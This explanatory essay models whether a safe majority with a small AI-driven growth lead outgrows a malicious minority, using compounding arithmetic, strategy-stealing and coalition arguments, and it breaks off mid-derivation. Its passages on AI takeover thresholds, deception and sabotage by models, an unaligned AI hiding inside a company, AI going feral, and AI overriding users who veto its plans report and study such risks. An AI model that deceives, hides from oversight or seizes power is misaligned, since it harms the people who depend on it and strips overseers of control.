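# Can a safe majority with a small AI lead outgrow a malicious minority?

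## The question and its basic arithmetic

Whoever runs an AI system that does useful work can spend what it earns on more computers, run more AI systems on them and earn more, so AI-powered resources compound like savings that earn interest. Most people and organisations that hold these resources want to use them for ordinary purposes such as profit, research, public services and national defence. A few might want to kill very large numbers of people or take over a country, and an AI system might itself come to pursue such goals.

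One hopeful argument relies only on compounding. Suppose that well-behaved actors start with nearly all the resources, and that their resources grow slightly faster than those of the dangerous few. The dangerous few then hold a smaller share of the total every year, without anyone having to identify or disarm them. If the argument holds, a modest lead for the safe side would replace much of the surveillance and enforcement that governments would otherwise need.

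The question first arose as the opposite worry, that resources invested in unsafe AI could compound faster than resources invested safely, gradually shrinking humanity's proportional influence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2015 post on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which is also on the Arbital wiki as *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*.

The same simple algebra applies to both versions. It shows that the hopeful claim is correct in a limited sense, and that a safe majority with a small advantage would outgrow a malicious minority very slowly.

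### Who is on each side, and what they hold

The *safe majority* means the people and AI systems that hold most resources and do not use them to cause catastrophic harm or seize power illegitimately. The *malicious minority* means the people or AI systems that would use their resources to do either.

These definitions classify actors by purpose, which gives some odd results. A fraud ring that uses AI to empty bank accounts counts as safe because it wants money and isn't planning a massacre or a coup. An investor quietly saving to build a pandemic pathogen counts as malicious years before breaking any law. A well-meaning company can also unknowingly host part of the malicious minority. If an AI system on its servers would use the computing time it controls to seize power, that computing time counts as malicious, however the company records it.

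Some sources define the minority differently, which affects how their numbers should be read. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a 2026 mathematical model from an open research group, tracks "uncooperative" AI, meaning behaviour that mature later audits would flag as undesirable to developers and that tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. Unlike the definitions above, which count actors, the model counts tasks, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. The pool starts at 5% of AI labour. EleutherAI based that figure on an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5%, drawn from deception in ChatGPT traffic and sabotage by Google's Gemini models in simulated coding and research work, and assumed that monitors catch about half of what happens. Very little of that behaviour is related to catastrophe, so the 5%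 is not an estimate of the malicious share, though the model's mathematics is useful.

*Resources* covers computing power, money, physical capital such as factories and power stations, and AI labour, the work that AI systems do. Grouping these is defensible because each can be used to get the others. Money buys chips, chips run AI labour, and AI labour earns money and designs factories. But using a single growth rate for all of them is a simplification, because it hides differences such as a thousand chips doing more for a group with good engineers than for a group with none.

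The *malicious share* is the malicious minority's resources divided by everyone's resources. The *odds* are malicious resources divided by safe resources, so a malicious share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The share is easier to picture, but the derivation uses the odds because they are easier to calculate with.

### From two growth rates to one formula

Let the safe side start with resources S₀ and grow at a yearly rate g, and let the malicious side start with M₀ and grow at a yearly rate m. Both rates compound continuously, meaning that growth starts to earn further growth at once instead of at the end of the year. (A continuous rate of 20% adds about 22% over a calendar year.) After t years the two sides hold:

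safe resources = S₀ × e^(gt)

malicious resources = M₀ × e^(mt)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the odds:

odds at time t = starting odds × e^(−(g − m) × t)

The *growth gap*, g − m, is the safe side's yearly growth rate minus the malicious side's, in percentage points. The odds shrink by the same proportion every year, and that proportion depends only on the gap. For example, the odds shrink exactly as fast when the two sides grow at 20% and 18% as when they grow at 4% and 2%.

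If the gap is zero, the exponent is zero and the share never moves. A malicious minority with 1% today has 1% in a thousand years, however rich everybody becomes. Compounding takes no side. All the work in the hopeful argument comes from the gap, and so everything depends on whether the safe side really does grow faster. (One reason to doubt it is the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that whatever one side does to gain influence the other can copy.)

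Biologists use the same formula for competing strains of cells, and they have tested it. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives it for a mixture of drug-resistant and drug-sensitive tumour cells. The resistant cells had a relative fitness of 90 to 95%, and some cultures started with one resistant cell for every 99 sensitive ones, which is close to the numbers in the example below. In flat cultures without the drug, the resistant cells' share fell about as fast as the strains' separate growth rates predicted. However, a batch of resistant cells that had spent months away from the drug did clearly worse in the mixture than its separate growth rate implied. In three-dimensional clumps, where cells compete for space and oxygen, crowding increased the resistant cells' disadvantage.

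The derivation assumes that each strain grows exponentially and that the strains do not interact. Cells in a dish sometimes meet these conditions. People and AI systems trade with, steal from, recruit and arrest one another, so for them the formula is only a baseline, to which the effects of those interactions must be added.

The same result in terms of the share s, with time measured in years, is a differential equation:

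ds/dt = −(growth gap) × s × (1 − s)

The malicious share falls each year by the product of the growth gap, the malicious share and the safe share. This product is small when the malicious share is small, so small minorities change slowly. With a gap of 2 percentage points, a malicious share of one half falls by half a percentage point a year, while a share of 1% falls by about a fiftieth of a percentage point. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, describes the pattern for a mutant in a growing population. Under a constant difference in growth rates, the odds change exponentially and the share follows a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, with a 1% minority at the lower end.

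### The running example

In a simple example, the safe majority starts with 99 units of resources and the malicious minority with 1, so the malicious share is 1%. The safe side grows at 20% a year and the malicious side at 18%, both continuously compounded, for a growth gap of 2 percentage points.

The malicious share falls to 0.98% after one year and 0.82% after ten. After about 35 years, the safe side has doubled its resources ten times and the malicious side nine times. The ratio of malicious to safe resources has therefore halved, and the malicious share is about 0.5%.

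The odds fall tenfold when the gap multiplied by the time equals the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.303. With a gap of 0.02, that takes 2.303 / 0.02, or about 115 years. At that point the odds are 1 to 990 and the malicious share is a little over 0.1%.

Growth at 20% a year for 115 years multiplies the safe side's resources by ten billion. A company worth a million dollars at the start would end up worth ten quadrillion, roughly a hundred times the yearly output of today's world economy. Whether any economy could grow that much depends on the limits to growth, but under this argument the safe side must become ten billion times richer to cut the minority's odds from 1 in 99 to 1 in 990.

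The 115-year figure does not depend on the minority's starting share. If a malicious minority began at 5%, its odds would also take 115 years to fall tenfold, leaving it with a share of about 0.5%.

### Doublings matter more than years

AI might make economies grow much faster than 20% a year. That would shorten the wait in years, but the argument would still require the same amount of growth.

To see why, measure the gap against the safe side's own growth rate. The *relative growth gap* is the growth gap as a fraction of the safe side's growth rate, so in the running example it is 2 divided by 20, or one tenth. Write G for the total factor by which the safe side has grown since the start. Then G = e^(gt), and the odds formula becomes:

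odds at time t = starting odds × G^(−relative growth gap)

For a given relative gap, the change in the odds depends only on the safe side's total growth, not on how long that growth takes. With a relative gap of one tenth, the odds fall by a factor equal to the tenth root of that growth, so growing a thousandfold cuts them by about half and growing ten-billion-fold cuts them by a factor of ten.

The malicious side doubles nine times for every ten doublings of the safe side. For the odds to fall tenfold, it must fall 3.3 doublings behind, which takes 33 doublings of the safe side. The table gives the same count for other gaps, and its last column assumes that the safe side doubles every nine months.

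| Relative growth gap | Malicious growth if safe growth is 20% | Safe side's doublings for a tenfold fall in the odds | Safe side's total growth by then | Years at 20% growth | Years at one doubling per nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 332 | 10¹⁰⁰-fold | 1,151 | 249 |
| 10% | 18% | 33 | 10¹⁰-fold | 115 | 25 |
| 50% | 10% | 6.6 | 100-fold | 23 | 5 |

The nine-month doubling time comes from *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. It applies to the new AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter, which according to Epoch AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock of chips need not grow at the same pace, and other kinds of resources grow far more slowly, but the figure is adequate for illustrating a fast-growing world. At this rate, the tenfold fall that took 115 years takes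 25, though the safe side still has to double 33 times to achieve it.

EleutherAI also measure progress by the growth of AI labour. They leave calendar time out of their equations and note that a faster takeoff would compress the same trajectory into less time. Their central estimate is one doubling of AI labour every five months, with a range of three to seven. At five months per doubling, the 33 doublings would take about 14 years.

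All this assumes that the relative gap stays constant when growth speeds up, which is plausible for some causes of the gap but not for others. If secrecy takes a tenth of the output that the malicious side would otherwise reinvest, its growth rate is a tenth lower at any speed, so the relative gap is constant. If instead police seize a fixed 2% of the malicious side's holdings each year, the gap is 2 percentage points at any speed, and faster growth does not shorten the tenfold fall. It still takes 115 years, during which a safe side that doubles every nine months would double more than 150 times.

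The yearly gap is easy to confuse with the relative one, and biologists have done so. Chevin criticised the habit in experimental evolution of reporting fitness as a ratio of growth rates. If two pairs of strains have the same yearly difference in growth but one pair grows more slowly, the ratio makes selection look stronger in the slower pair, although the odds change at the same yearly rate in both. He also showed that reading the relative gap as the change per doubling overstates that change by a factor of 1.44 (1/ln 2). In the running example, each doubling reduces the odds by 6.7% rather than 10%, so a tenfold fall takes 33 doublings, not the 23 calculated from the mistaken reading.

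A relative gap of a few per cent may decide who wins over a long enough run, even though it looks negligible by this count. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post to the EleutherAI model, gives an example in which the uncooperative share of AI-development labour settles at around 25% in the central case. Making uncooperative work about 3 to 4% better at propagating itself tips the system into full takeover. The model includes flows that the odds formula leaves out, such as the accidental production of uncooperative AI by cooperative developers, and the post's author puts little weight on its outputs as predictions. It still illustrates how a small gap can change where a system ends up, but the change can be very slow. Under the odds formula alone, a relative gap of 3.5% needs about 95 doublings to change the odds tenfold.

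### If the malicious side grows faster

If the two growth rates are swapped, the malicious minority grows at 20% and the safe majority at 18%, so the minority's odds rise by 2% a year. For its share to grow from 1% to one half, the odds must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6, and dividing that by 0.02 gives 230 years.

The malicious share rises from 1% to 10% in the first 120 years and from 10% to 50% in the next 110. This could mislead an observer, because the minority would seem stuck at two or three per cent for most of a human lifetime, even though its advantage stays the same throughout.

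A 2-point gap therefore changes the balance slowly in either direction. Christiano had much larger gaps in mind. In a post on Arbital, he estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage in the current world would multiply proportional influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether one compares it with average growth or with the rate of return on other capital investments. He does not give the two rates, but a reader can calculate them with the odds formula.

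Suppose ordinary resources grow at a rate r and tenfold productivity means growth at 10r. The unsafe side then grows faster by 9r, and over ten years the odds rise in its favour by a factor of e^(90r). That factor is 30 if r is 3.8% a year, which is close to usual figures for world economic growth, and 1,000 if r is 7.7%, a believable long-run return on capital. Christiano may have used a rougher calculation, with base rates of 4% and 10% becoming 40% and 100%. Compounded annually for a decade, those rates multiply resources by 29 and 1,024, ignoring everyone else's growth. Both methods give results near his range and support the same conclusion.

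Strictly speaking, the multiplier applies to the ratio of the minority's share to the majority's, since no share can exceed 100%. A minority starting at 1% would hold 23% after ten years at the low end of Christiano's range and 91% at the high end. He concluded that even a very small amount of unsafe investment could quickly become a major global influence unless society responded strongly.

Now cut the advantage from tenfold to 10%. The unsafe side grows at 1.1r, the gap drops from 9r to 0.1r, and the exponent becomes ninety times smaller. Using the back-solved rates:

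| Advantage of the faster side | Rise in its odds over ten years | Time for a tenfold rise in its odds |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 30 to 1,000 times | 3 to 7 years |
| 10% | 4% to 8% | 300 to 600 years |

Christiano thought that society had a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, and that it was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. (His "efficiency" compares what different systems cost for the same task, within a model that belongs with the question of which side grows faster.)

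The running example is nearly a mirror image of the case that Christiano found manageable. One side grows at nine tenths of the other's rate and loses ground so gradually that there are generations in which to respond. This helps if the slower side is the safe one, but it also means that a malicious side would take generations to fade away. For that to happen within a couple of decades, the safe side would need an advantage closer to the ones that alarmed Christiano. For instance, if the malicious side grew at only a tenth of the safe side's rate, its odds would fall tenfold in under four doublings, or about 13 years at 20% growth.

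### A smaller share of a larger world

In the running example, the malicious minority keeps getting richer even as its share of the world's resources shrinks. Its resources grow at 18% a year, doubling about every four years. After 26 years its share has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, but it holds 100 units, as much as the entire world held at the start. After 115 years its share is down to 0.1%, and it has a billion times what it began with.

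Share and amount also diverge in the EleutherAI model, although there the uncooperative share rises. EleutherAI estimate that AI labour now contributes about a fifth as much to AI development as human labour does, and that 5% of it is uncooperative, which is equivalent to one hundredth of the human workforce. On their central path, the uncooperative share doubles to 10% by the time AI labour is about ten times the human contribution. The amount of uncooperative labour has then grown a hundredfold and equals the whole human workforce.

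The malicious share falls whenever the growth gap is positive, but the malicious side's absolute size falls only if its own growth rate drops below zero. In the running example, that would take a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Faster growth on the safe side can't cause this, because the safe side's growth rate does not appear in the formula for malicious resources. Shrinking the malicious side requires acting on it directly, for example by seizing its money or shutting down its computers.

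Whether the minority's share or its absolute resources matter more depends on what it is trying to do. If it has to outbid or outfight the safe side, its share matters, because the safe side has at least 99 units for each of the minority's. Other projects require something closer to a fixed amount of resources. Suppose that some catastrophic weapon requires 10 units, ten times what the minority owns today, and that this requirement doesn't change. In the running example, the minority reaches 10 units after about 13 years, when its share has fallen to 0.78%. If the safe side grew at 30% a year instead of 20%, the minority's share would be far lower by then, but it would reach 10 units on the same date.

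## Which side grows faster

The odds formula takes a growth gap as an input, and the 2 points in the running example are only an assumption. Estimating the real gap means listing what slows each side and comparing the lists. The neutral case, in which both sides are slowed equally and the gap is zero, is a useful starting point.

### If each side can copy the other

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagined that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its users don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together should keep 99%.

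The assumption in the title is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that wins them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Flexible influence is influence they can later use for whatever they want. "Stealing" here only means imitating.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a financial example. A hedge fund with a million dollars accidentally hands $100,000 to a competitor. It can split the remaining $900,000 into nine equal funds and have each one invest as the competitor does, which should preserve its 90% share. If it can't copy the competitor, whichever of the two grows faster eventually owns nearly everything.

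The same essay gives two reasons why copying might fail. The fund may not know what its competitor is doing, since investment firms guard their methods. Or it may know but be unable to copy it, for example because it lacks the machine-learning engineers the method needs. The two problems interact, because a fund with the competitor's source code and data could manage without the engineers.

Christiano asked whether a safe majority could keep its share, but the hopeful argument requires the majority to increase it. If each side can copy the other, a malicious group can adopt every cheaper data centre and better trading system that the safe side invents, and the malicious share stays at 1%. The safe side grows faster only if it has an advantage the malicious side can't copy.

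### The coalition argument

Christiano took the reasoning from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide one unit of something valuable among the players. Nobody's share is negative, and unknown facts about the world may affect the division. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares.

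Suppose 99 players form a coalition against one outsider, and they know how he chooses his action, including any randomness. Each of the 99 independently chooses in the same way. Because the rules are the same for every player, all 100 expect equal shares, so the outsider expects 1% and the coalition 99%. Against a larger minority, the majority divides into teams of the minority's size, and each team copies the minority's joint strategy.

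The guarantee weakens when the majority is narrower. Three players against two can form only one team of two, with one player left over, so they can count on only half the total. Readers of Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee exists. For example, suppose five players each put in a dollar and choose red or blue, and the smaller colour group divides all the money. The two minority players always choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, they lose everything. If they split two and one, one of them shares the pot with one minority player, so the majority gets $2.50 of the $5.

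Small groups don't have this protection. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular action share the prize. A majority can agree on one action picked at random from a very long list, and it can then take nearly all of the prize because outsiders have almost no chance of guessing that action.

The theorem is easier to apply to games than to the world. It requires the majority to know the minority's strategy, and Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. She also noted that the teams need no more coordination than the minority has, which helps a quarrelsome majority. The best way to gain resources also depends on circumstances. A smuggler's route is useless to someone in another country, so the majority has to copy the smuggler's way of finding routes, and Taylor thought it unclear how to do that.

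Christiano treated the assumption as a crude approximation. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he described it as something one would assume for the sake of argument, and he agreed that the project of making it true could use a better name. The post discusses eleven ways the assumption could fail, including a failure to align AI. Several of them, including threats, recklessness and the fragility of human bodies, mostly affect whether a minority can do decisive harm, while the others affect growth rates.

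### The price of safety

The safe side's most discussed handicap is the *safety cost*, the output or speed that an actor gives up to use AI safely. Christiano's 2015 post on Arbital has a simple model of it. A system's *efficiency* compares its cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same work. Its *safety* is the fraction of its output that the user captures, with the rest going to any other ends the system pursues. The user's return is the product of the two.

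Suppose a fully safe system is 90% efficient, and a fully efficient rival diverts a fifth of its output to its own ends. The safe system gives its user 90 units and the rival gives 80, so even a selfish user picks the safe one. If the safe system is only 50% efficient, the selfish user picks the rival. At 10% efficiency, they would tolerate a rival that diverts almost nine tenths of its output.

Self-interest therefore offsets only part of the disadvantage of using safe systems, because the model includes only the user's own losses, and most victims of a catastrophe would be other people. Christiano also expected some users to choose unsafe systems because they share the systems' goals, or because someone who shares those goals is paying them.

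If owners reinvest what their systems produce, a 10% efficiency gap cuts their growth rate by a tenth, so a safe side that could have grown at 20% grows at 18%. If the malicious side has no handicaps of its own, it grows at 20%. These are the rates from the running example, swapped, and the minority's share rises from 1% to one half in 230 years.

Christiano thought society could probably handle a gap of this size because mild pressures would offset it. Researchers prefer to work on projects they think help people, so unsafe projects would find hiring a little harder. Regulators would only need to make such projects slightly more difficult, and action by the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough. He doubted that governments could block AI that was many times more efficient than the safe kind, and compared the task to nuclear disarmament. So raising safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency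 is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and the last few per cent matter less.

These thresholds are Christiano's judgements about what society can cope with. They don't tell anyone what safeguards cost. Finding that out means translating performance, price and delay into growth:

- **Price.** Suppose monitoring adds 5% to a company's computing bill, and computing is half of its costs. Total costs rise by 2.5%, each dollar buys about 2.4% less output, and a growth rate of 20% becomes 19.5%.
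- **Performance.** If a model refuses or botches 1% of legitimate work because of its safeguards, and nobody redoes that work, growth falls from 20% to 19.8%.
- **Delay.** A single month of extra testing costs a month of growth, which at 20% a year raises the malicious side's odds by 1.7%, once. If every yearly generation of AI takes 13 months instead of 12, and growth keeps pace with the generations, the rate falls from 20% to 18.5% and stays there.

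It matters whether safety requires a one-off effort or continuing work, because a one-off effort, even a large one, doesn't change the gap between the two sides' growth rates once it is over. Some people expect a period of intensive work to produce AI that can be trusted to keep its successors safe, after which safety will take little further effort. Others expect the extra work to continue for as long as the competition lasts.

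The malicious side also has to do some safety work. A terrorist who gives his AI system access to money and laboratories wants it to obey him, so he must test and monitor it. He can skip the safeguards that protect everyone else, such as refusing dangerous requests and screening customers. Only these skipped safeguards count toward the growth advantage he gets from doing less safety work. AI systems that pursue their own goals can skip more, although they too benefit from having successors that share those goals.

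### Spending, scruples and coordination

People want to enjoy some of their wealth now, while an AI system with long-term aims might save everything. Suppose humans hold 99 units of resources and put only a tenth of them towards long-run influence, while the AI holds 1 unit and invests all of it. The humans then invest 9.9 units and the AI 1, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence.

Christiano wrote that caring more about the long term may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage but doesn't change the basic dynamics. That is right if people divide their wealth once and then let the invested part compound. If they spend a fraction of their returns every year, their growth slows permanently. If both sides earn 20% a year, a safe side that spends a tenth of its returns grows at 18%, which again swaps the two rates of the running example. If it spends nine tenths, it grows at 2%, and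 a malicious side that reinvests everything goes from 1% of total wealth to half in about 26 years.

The computer engineer Wei Dai thought it too glib to treat the loss of influence as a one-time loss. He argued that if people would decide on reflection that they should have saved far more, even a single loss could waste much of the future's value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people neglecting the long term, and particularly about them handing resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

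How much this helps a malicious minority depends on its own spending habits. The money gang leaders spend on villas earns no return, and neither does the money a group spends on a secret weapons laboratory. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the similar example of an AI that turns its resources into paperclips and gains no power from them. The dangerous case here is a group that saves and invests for decades before acting.

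Scruples slow the safe side's growth when lying, stealing or exploiting people would be profitable even after expected penalties. But the safe majority is defined by its purpose, so it includes plenty of crooks without such scruples. Its honest members also benefit from their honesty, because lenders and customers prefer people who keep their word. The net slowdown could be quite small, at least where courts work.

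Taylor's theorem shows that rivalry within the safe majority matters less for growth than one might think, even though its companies and governments spend part of their effort thwarting one another. The majority needs groups that are each as large and as well organised as the minority, but it doesn't need a common plan. Rivalry does more damage where the majority needs something that benefits everyone, such as tracing money or guarding dangerous technology, because each member would prefer the others to provide it.

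### When the user is the bottleneck

Dai also raised a deeper objection to strategy-stealing. Many researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that it respects its users' wishes and lets them correct it. But users make mistakes, including failing to understand complicated strategies. An AI that defers to a confused user will do worse than an unaligned AI that acts on its own judgement, and the user can't tell it to copy a plan he doesn't understand. Dai concluded that corrigibility and long-term competitiveness are in tension.

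Christiano answered that he had broad wishes in mind. A user would ask the AI to make money and ensure that the user keeps control of the money, rather than order it to start a car company because car companies sound profitable. The AI could then use any strategy it understood, including ones its user couldn't understand.

Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anybody. To Dai, Christiano seemed to treat the wishes as narrow when arguing that the AI was safe and as broad when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano said that those narrow methods were steps in training. He said the AI that people finally use would serve their preferences on reflection, roughly what they would want after careful thought. It would learn from an even smarter AI that knows everything the unaligned AIs know about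 which resources are worth having.

This answers the objection only if AI can work out what people would want on reflection and people let it act on the result. Another commenter, riceissa, saw a difficulty with the second part. Reflection is meant to change people's minds, so a user who hasn't yet reflected may be unhappy with what the AI does for him. Letting him stop the AI would defeat the strategy, but preventing him from stopping it would take away the control that made it safe. Each good plan that a user vetoes is growth given up for safety, and this loss could increase as AI plans become harder to follow.

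### What slows the malicious side

Malicious groups of humans are usually small, and the best AI systems take enormous computing power to develop. A group can rent someone else's system, but then it has to hide its purpose from the supplier. Building a leading laboratory in secret would be harder still, because it would need so many chips and staff.

Secrecy costs money in other ways. The group can't advertise for experts, show its accounts to a bank or sue a supplier who cheats it. Members may inform on each other, so leaders divide the work into compartments and spend time on loyalty checks. If the authorities identify the group, they can cut it off from chips and banking and seize what it owns. But secrecy also stops the majority from imitating the group's methods, so a malicious group with a very profitable method might keep it to itself.

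It is hard to estimate how fast a malicious minority would grow from the experience of existing outlaw states. North Korea has remained poor under heavy sanctions, but its economic policies would probably have kept it poor anyway, so we can't tell from its record how much exclusion slows growth. It also built nuclear weapons while under sanctions, which shows that a country with a slow-growing economy can still finance one high-priority project.

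AI could weaken some of the malicious minority's handicaps. A group that replaces members with AI labour has fewer potential informers and needs to recruit fewer experts. An unaligned AI hidden inside a large company may escape nearly all of these handicaps, because it uses the company's chips and reputation. Its main risk is that the company will look for it.

Almost everything on the list depends on detection. Banks refuse known terrorists, but they serve a respectable investor who is secretly saving for a pathogen. Using a single growth rate for the malicious side hides this difference between detected and undetected actors, which matters more than it appears to.

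Suppose half of the malicious resources belong to known outlaws and grow at 10% a year. The other half belong to people whose purpose nobody suspects, and grow at 20%, the same rate as the safe side. The malicious average is 15%, so the gap between the two sides' growth rates starts at 5 points, well above the running example's 2. But because the hidden half grows faster than the exposed half, after 20 years it makes up 88% of the malicious side, the average growth rate has risen to 18.8%, and the gap has shrunk to 1.2 points. The malicious share never falls below about 0.5%, the hidden half's initial share. With a constant gap of 2 points, it would fall below that level after 35 years and keep falling.

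### Does selection favour selfish AI?

The hidden half undergoes natural selection in its simplest form, and some researchers expect selection to work against humans in general. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions without genes, because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some far more than others.

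Hendrycks then argues that the variants that spread fastest will tend to be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over somebody's job can be selfish in this sense. Systems willing to deceive and seek power have more ways to spread than other systems, and companies under competitive pressure will adopt them. He points out that an AI can win customers by being useful or by only appearing useful.

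Selfishness in this sense covers much more than malice, so even if Hendrycks is right, it doesn't follow that people planning massacres will grow fastest. Lewontin's conditions don't determine which side wins either. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. With only two types, safe and malicious, it reduces to the equation already given for the malicious share, in which the sign of the growth gap is an input. Hendrycks supplies the sign by arguing that selfishness is an advantage.

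The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute that step in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development might meet Lewontin's conditions, but regard them as a bare minimum that very different processes can satisfy. For example, wolves evolved by natural selection, while people bred dogs, often to be docile. In their view, AI developers resemble breeders. Developers can predict some of the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small mutations, and borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent that selection works on. Boudry and Friederich argue that fierce competition between companies needn't produce aggressive products, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies.

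They agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive, selection could make them very dangerous. Boudry returned to this in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a response to a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. They warn that AI able to evolve might become risky long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest, but that it would be very hard to reverse because the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that leave descendants. He gives the example of infectious diseases in humans, of which only smallpox has been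 eradicated.

The breeder reply is persuasive for AI that stays under the control of well-meaning people who can tell what they are breeding. It is weaker where buyers can't distinguish a useful system from one that only appears useful. It also doesn't reduce the worry about malicious humans, who can breed AI for whatever serves their purpose.

Selection also acts within the safe majority. Other things being equal, companies that spend less on safeguards grow faster than careful ones, so over time they own a larger share of the majority's resources. This raises the majority's average growth rate and widens the gap in its favour, but leaves each unit of its resources less protected. Whether AI systems and their owners keep their aims through this process is a separate question.

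### A safety cost that rises and falls

The effort needed to keep AI safe will probably change as AI improves, and one argument is that it will peak partway through. Systems about as clever as humans have few ways to cause an irreversible catastrophe by themselves, so keeping them safe enough takes fairly little effort. Systems far beyond human ability would be extremely dangerous if unsafe, but by then researchers may have learned how to build AI that is safe by design. Safety would take the most effort in between, when AI is moderately better than people and the methods for controlling it are still immature.

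The burden of safety depends partly on whether AI speeds up capabilities research or safety research first. Capabilities research may come first because its progress is easier to measure, for example by testing whether a program runs faster. That would increase the burden, whereas speeding up safety research first would reduce it. AI might also make it easier for companies and governments to agree to share the burden. This is all speculative, and it assumes that what people learn about controlling one kind of AI still applies to the next.

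The average slowdown from safeguards can hide a period when the safe side falls far behind, because the odds depend on the growth gap added up over the years. Suppose the malicious side grows at 18% a year and the safe side would grow at 20% without safeguards. For ten years, safeguards reduce the safe side's growth rate by 5%, to 19%, so it gains 1 point a year. For the next five years, they reduce it by 40%, to 12%, so the safe side loses 6 points a year. It has then gained 10 points and lost 30. If the reduction returns to 5%, the safe side needs another 20 years to get the malicious share back to 1%. Over the same 35 years, the steady gap in the running example would have halved that share.

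### A checklist for estimating the gap

The table combines the recurring factors. Both sides start from a return of 25% a year, and each handicap subtracts percentage points. The figures are invented so that they add up to the running example, and anyone with better figures can replace them.

| Factor | What to find out | Effect on the growth gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cost | How much output do safeguards take that the malicious side doesn't also give up? (Here a tenth of the return.) | −2.5 |
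| Present wants | How much more of its returns does the safe side spend? | −1.5 |
| Scruples | How much profit does it forgo by refusing certain means, after counting the rewards of honesty? | −0.5 |
| Coordination and vetoes | How much does it lose through rivalry and by overruling good advice from AI? | −0.5 |
| Scale | How much less does a small group earn on each unit of resources? | +2 |
| Secrecy | What does it cost the malicious side to hide its purpose? | +1 |
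| Exclusion | How much does it lose by being unable to trade, borrow or buy chips openly? | +2 |
| Law enforcement | What fraction of its resources do the authorities seize each year? | +1 |
| Distrust | How much does it spend on guarding against its own members? | +1 |
| **Growth gap** | Safe side 20%, malicious side 18% | **+2** |

One-off costs, such as a single delay for testing, stay out of the table. They multiply the starting odds instead.

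The gap of 2 points is the difference between the malicious side's handicaps, which total 7 points, and the safe side's, which total 5, so a moderate error in any large handicap can change the gap's sign. If safeguards take a fifth of the safe side's return instead of a tenth, the safety cost is 5 points, the gap becomes −0.5, and the malicious share grows. If the safeguards cost nothing, the gap is 4.5 points, and the odds fall tenfold in 51 years instead of 115.

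The effect of detection has to be calculated separately for the hidden and exposed parts of the malicious side. Suppose again that nobody suspects half of it. Secrecy still slows the hidden half, but exclusion and law enforcement don't, so it grows at 21%, a point faster than the safe side. The exposed half grows at 18%. The average is 19.5%, so the safe side at first grows half a point faster than the malicious side as a whole. After 23 years the hidden part is twice as large as the exposed part and the two sides grow equally fast. From then on, the malicious share rises.

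## How the growth model changes the answer

The running example assumes that both sides grow at fixed rates indefinitely. Advanced AI could make growth accelerate, and physical limits will eventually slow it down. If the safe side's only advantage is a constant relative growth gap, acceleration just brings the same results sooner, because the odds depend on the safe side's total growth. But the safe side may also reach each level of technology some months before the malicious side, or benefit from being much larger. The value of both advantages depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve.

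### A time lead under three growth models

Suppose both sides follow the same growth path, but the malicious side is always a time L behind. Write Y(t) for what one unit of the safe side's starting resources has become by time t. A unit on the malicious side has only become Y(t − L), so the safe side is ahead, unit for unit, by a factor of:

advantage = Y(t) / Y(t − L)

This ratio is the safe side's growth over the most recent period of length L. A one-year lead is worth one year of growth, which may be large or small. The malicious side's odds are the odds it would have without the lead, divided by this ratio.

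Under exponential growth at a rate g, a lead of L years gives an advantage of e^(gL), which does not change over time. For a one-year lead at 20% growth a year, the advantage is 1.22, so a minority that would otherwise hold 1% holds 0.82%. The 2-point gap in growth rates in the running example takes ten years to reduce the minority's share that far, but it continues to reduce it afterwards.

Under *hyperbolic growth*, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size already reached. The simplest formula is Y(t) = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains before T. A year before T the next doubling takes six months, the one after it three months, and the one after that six weeks. The malicious side is on the curve 1/(T − t + L), so:

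advantage = 1 + L / (T − t)

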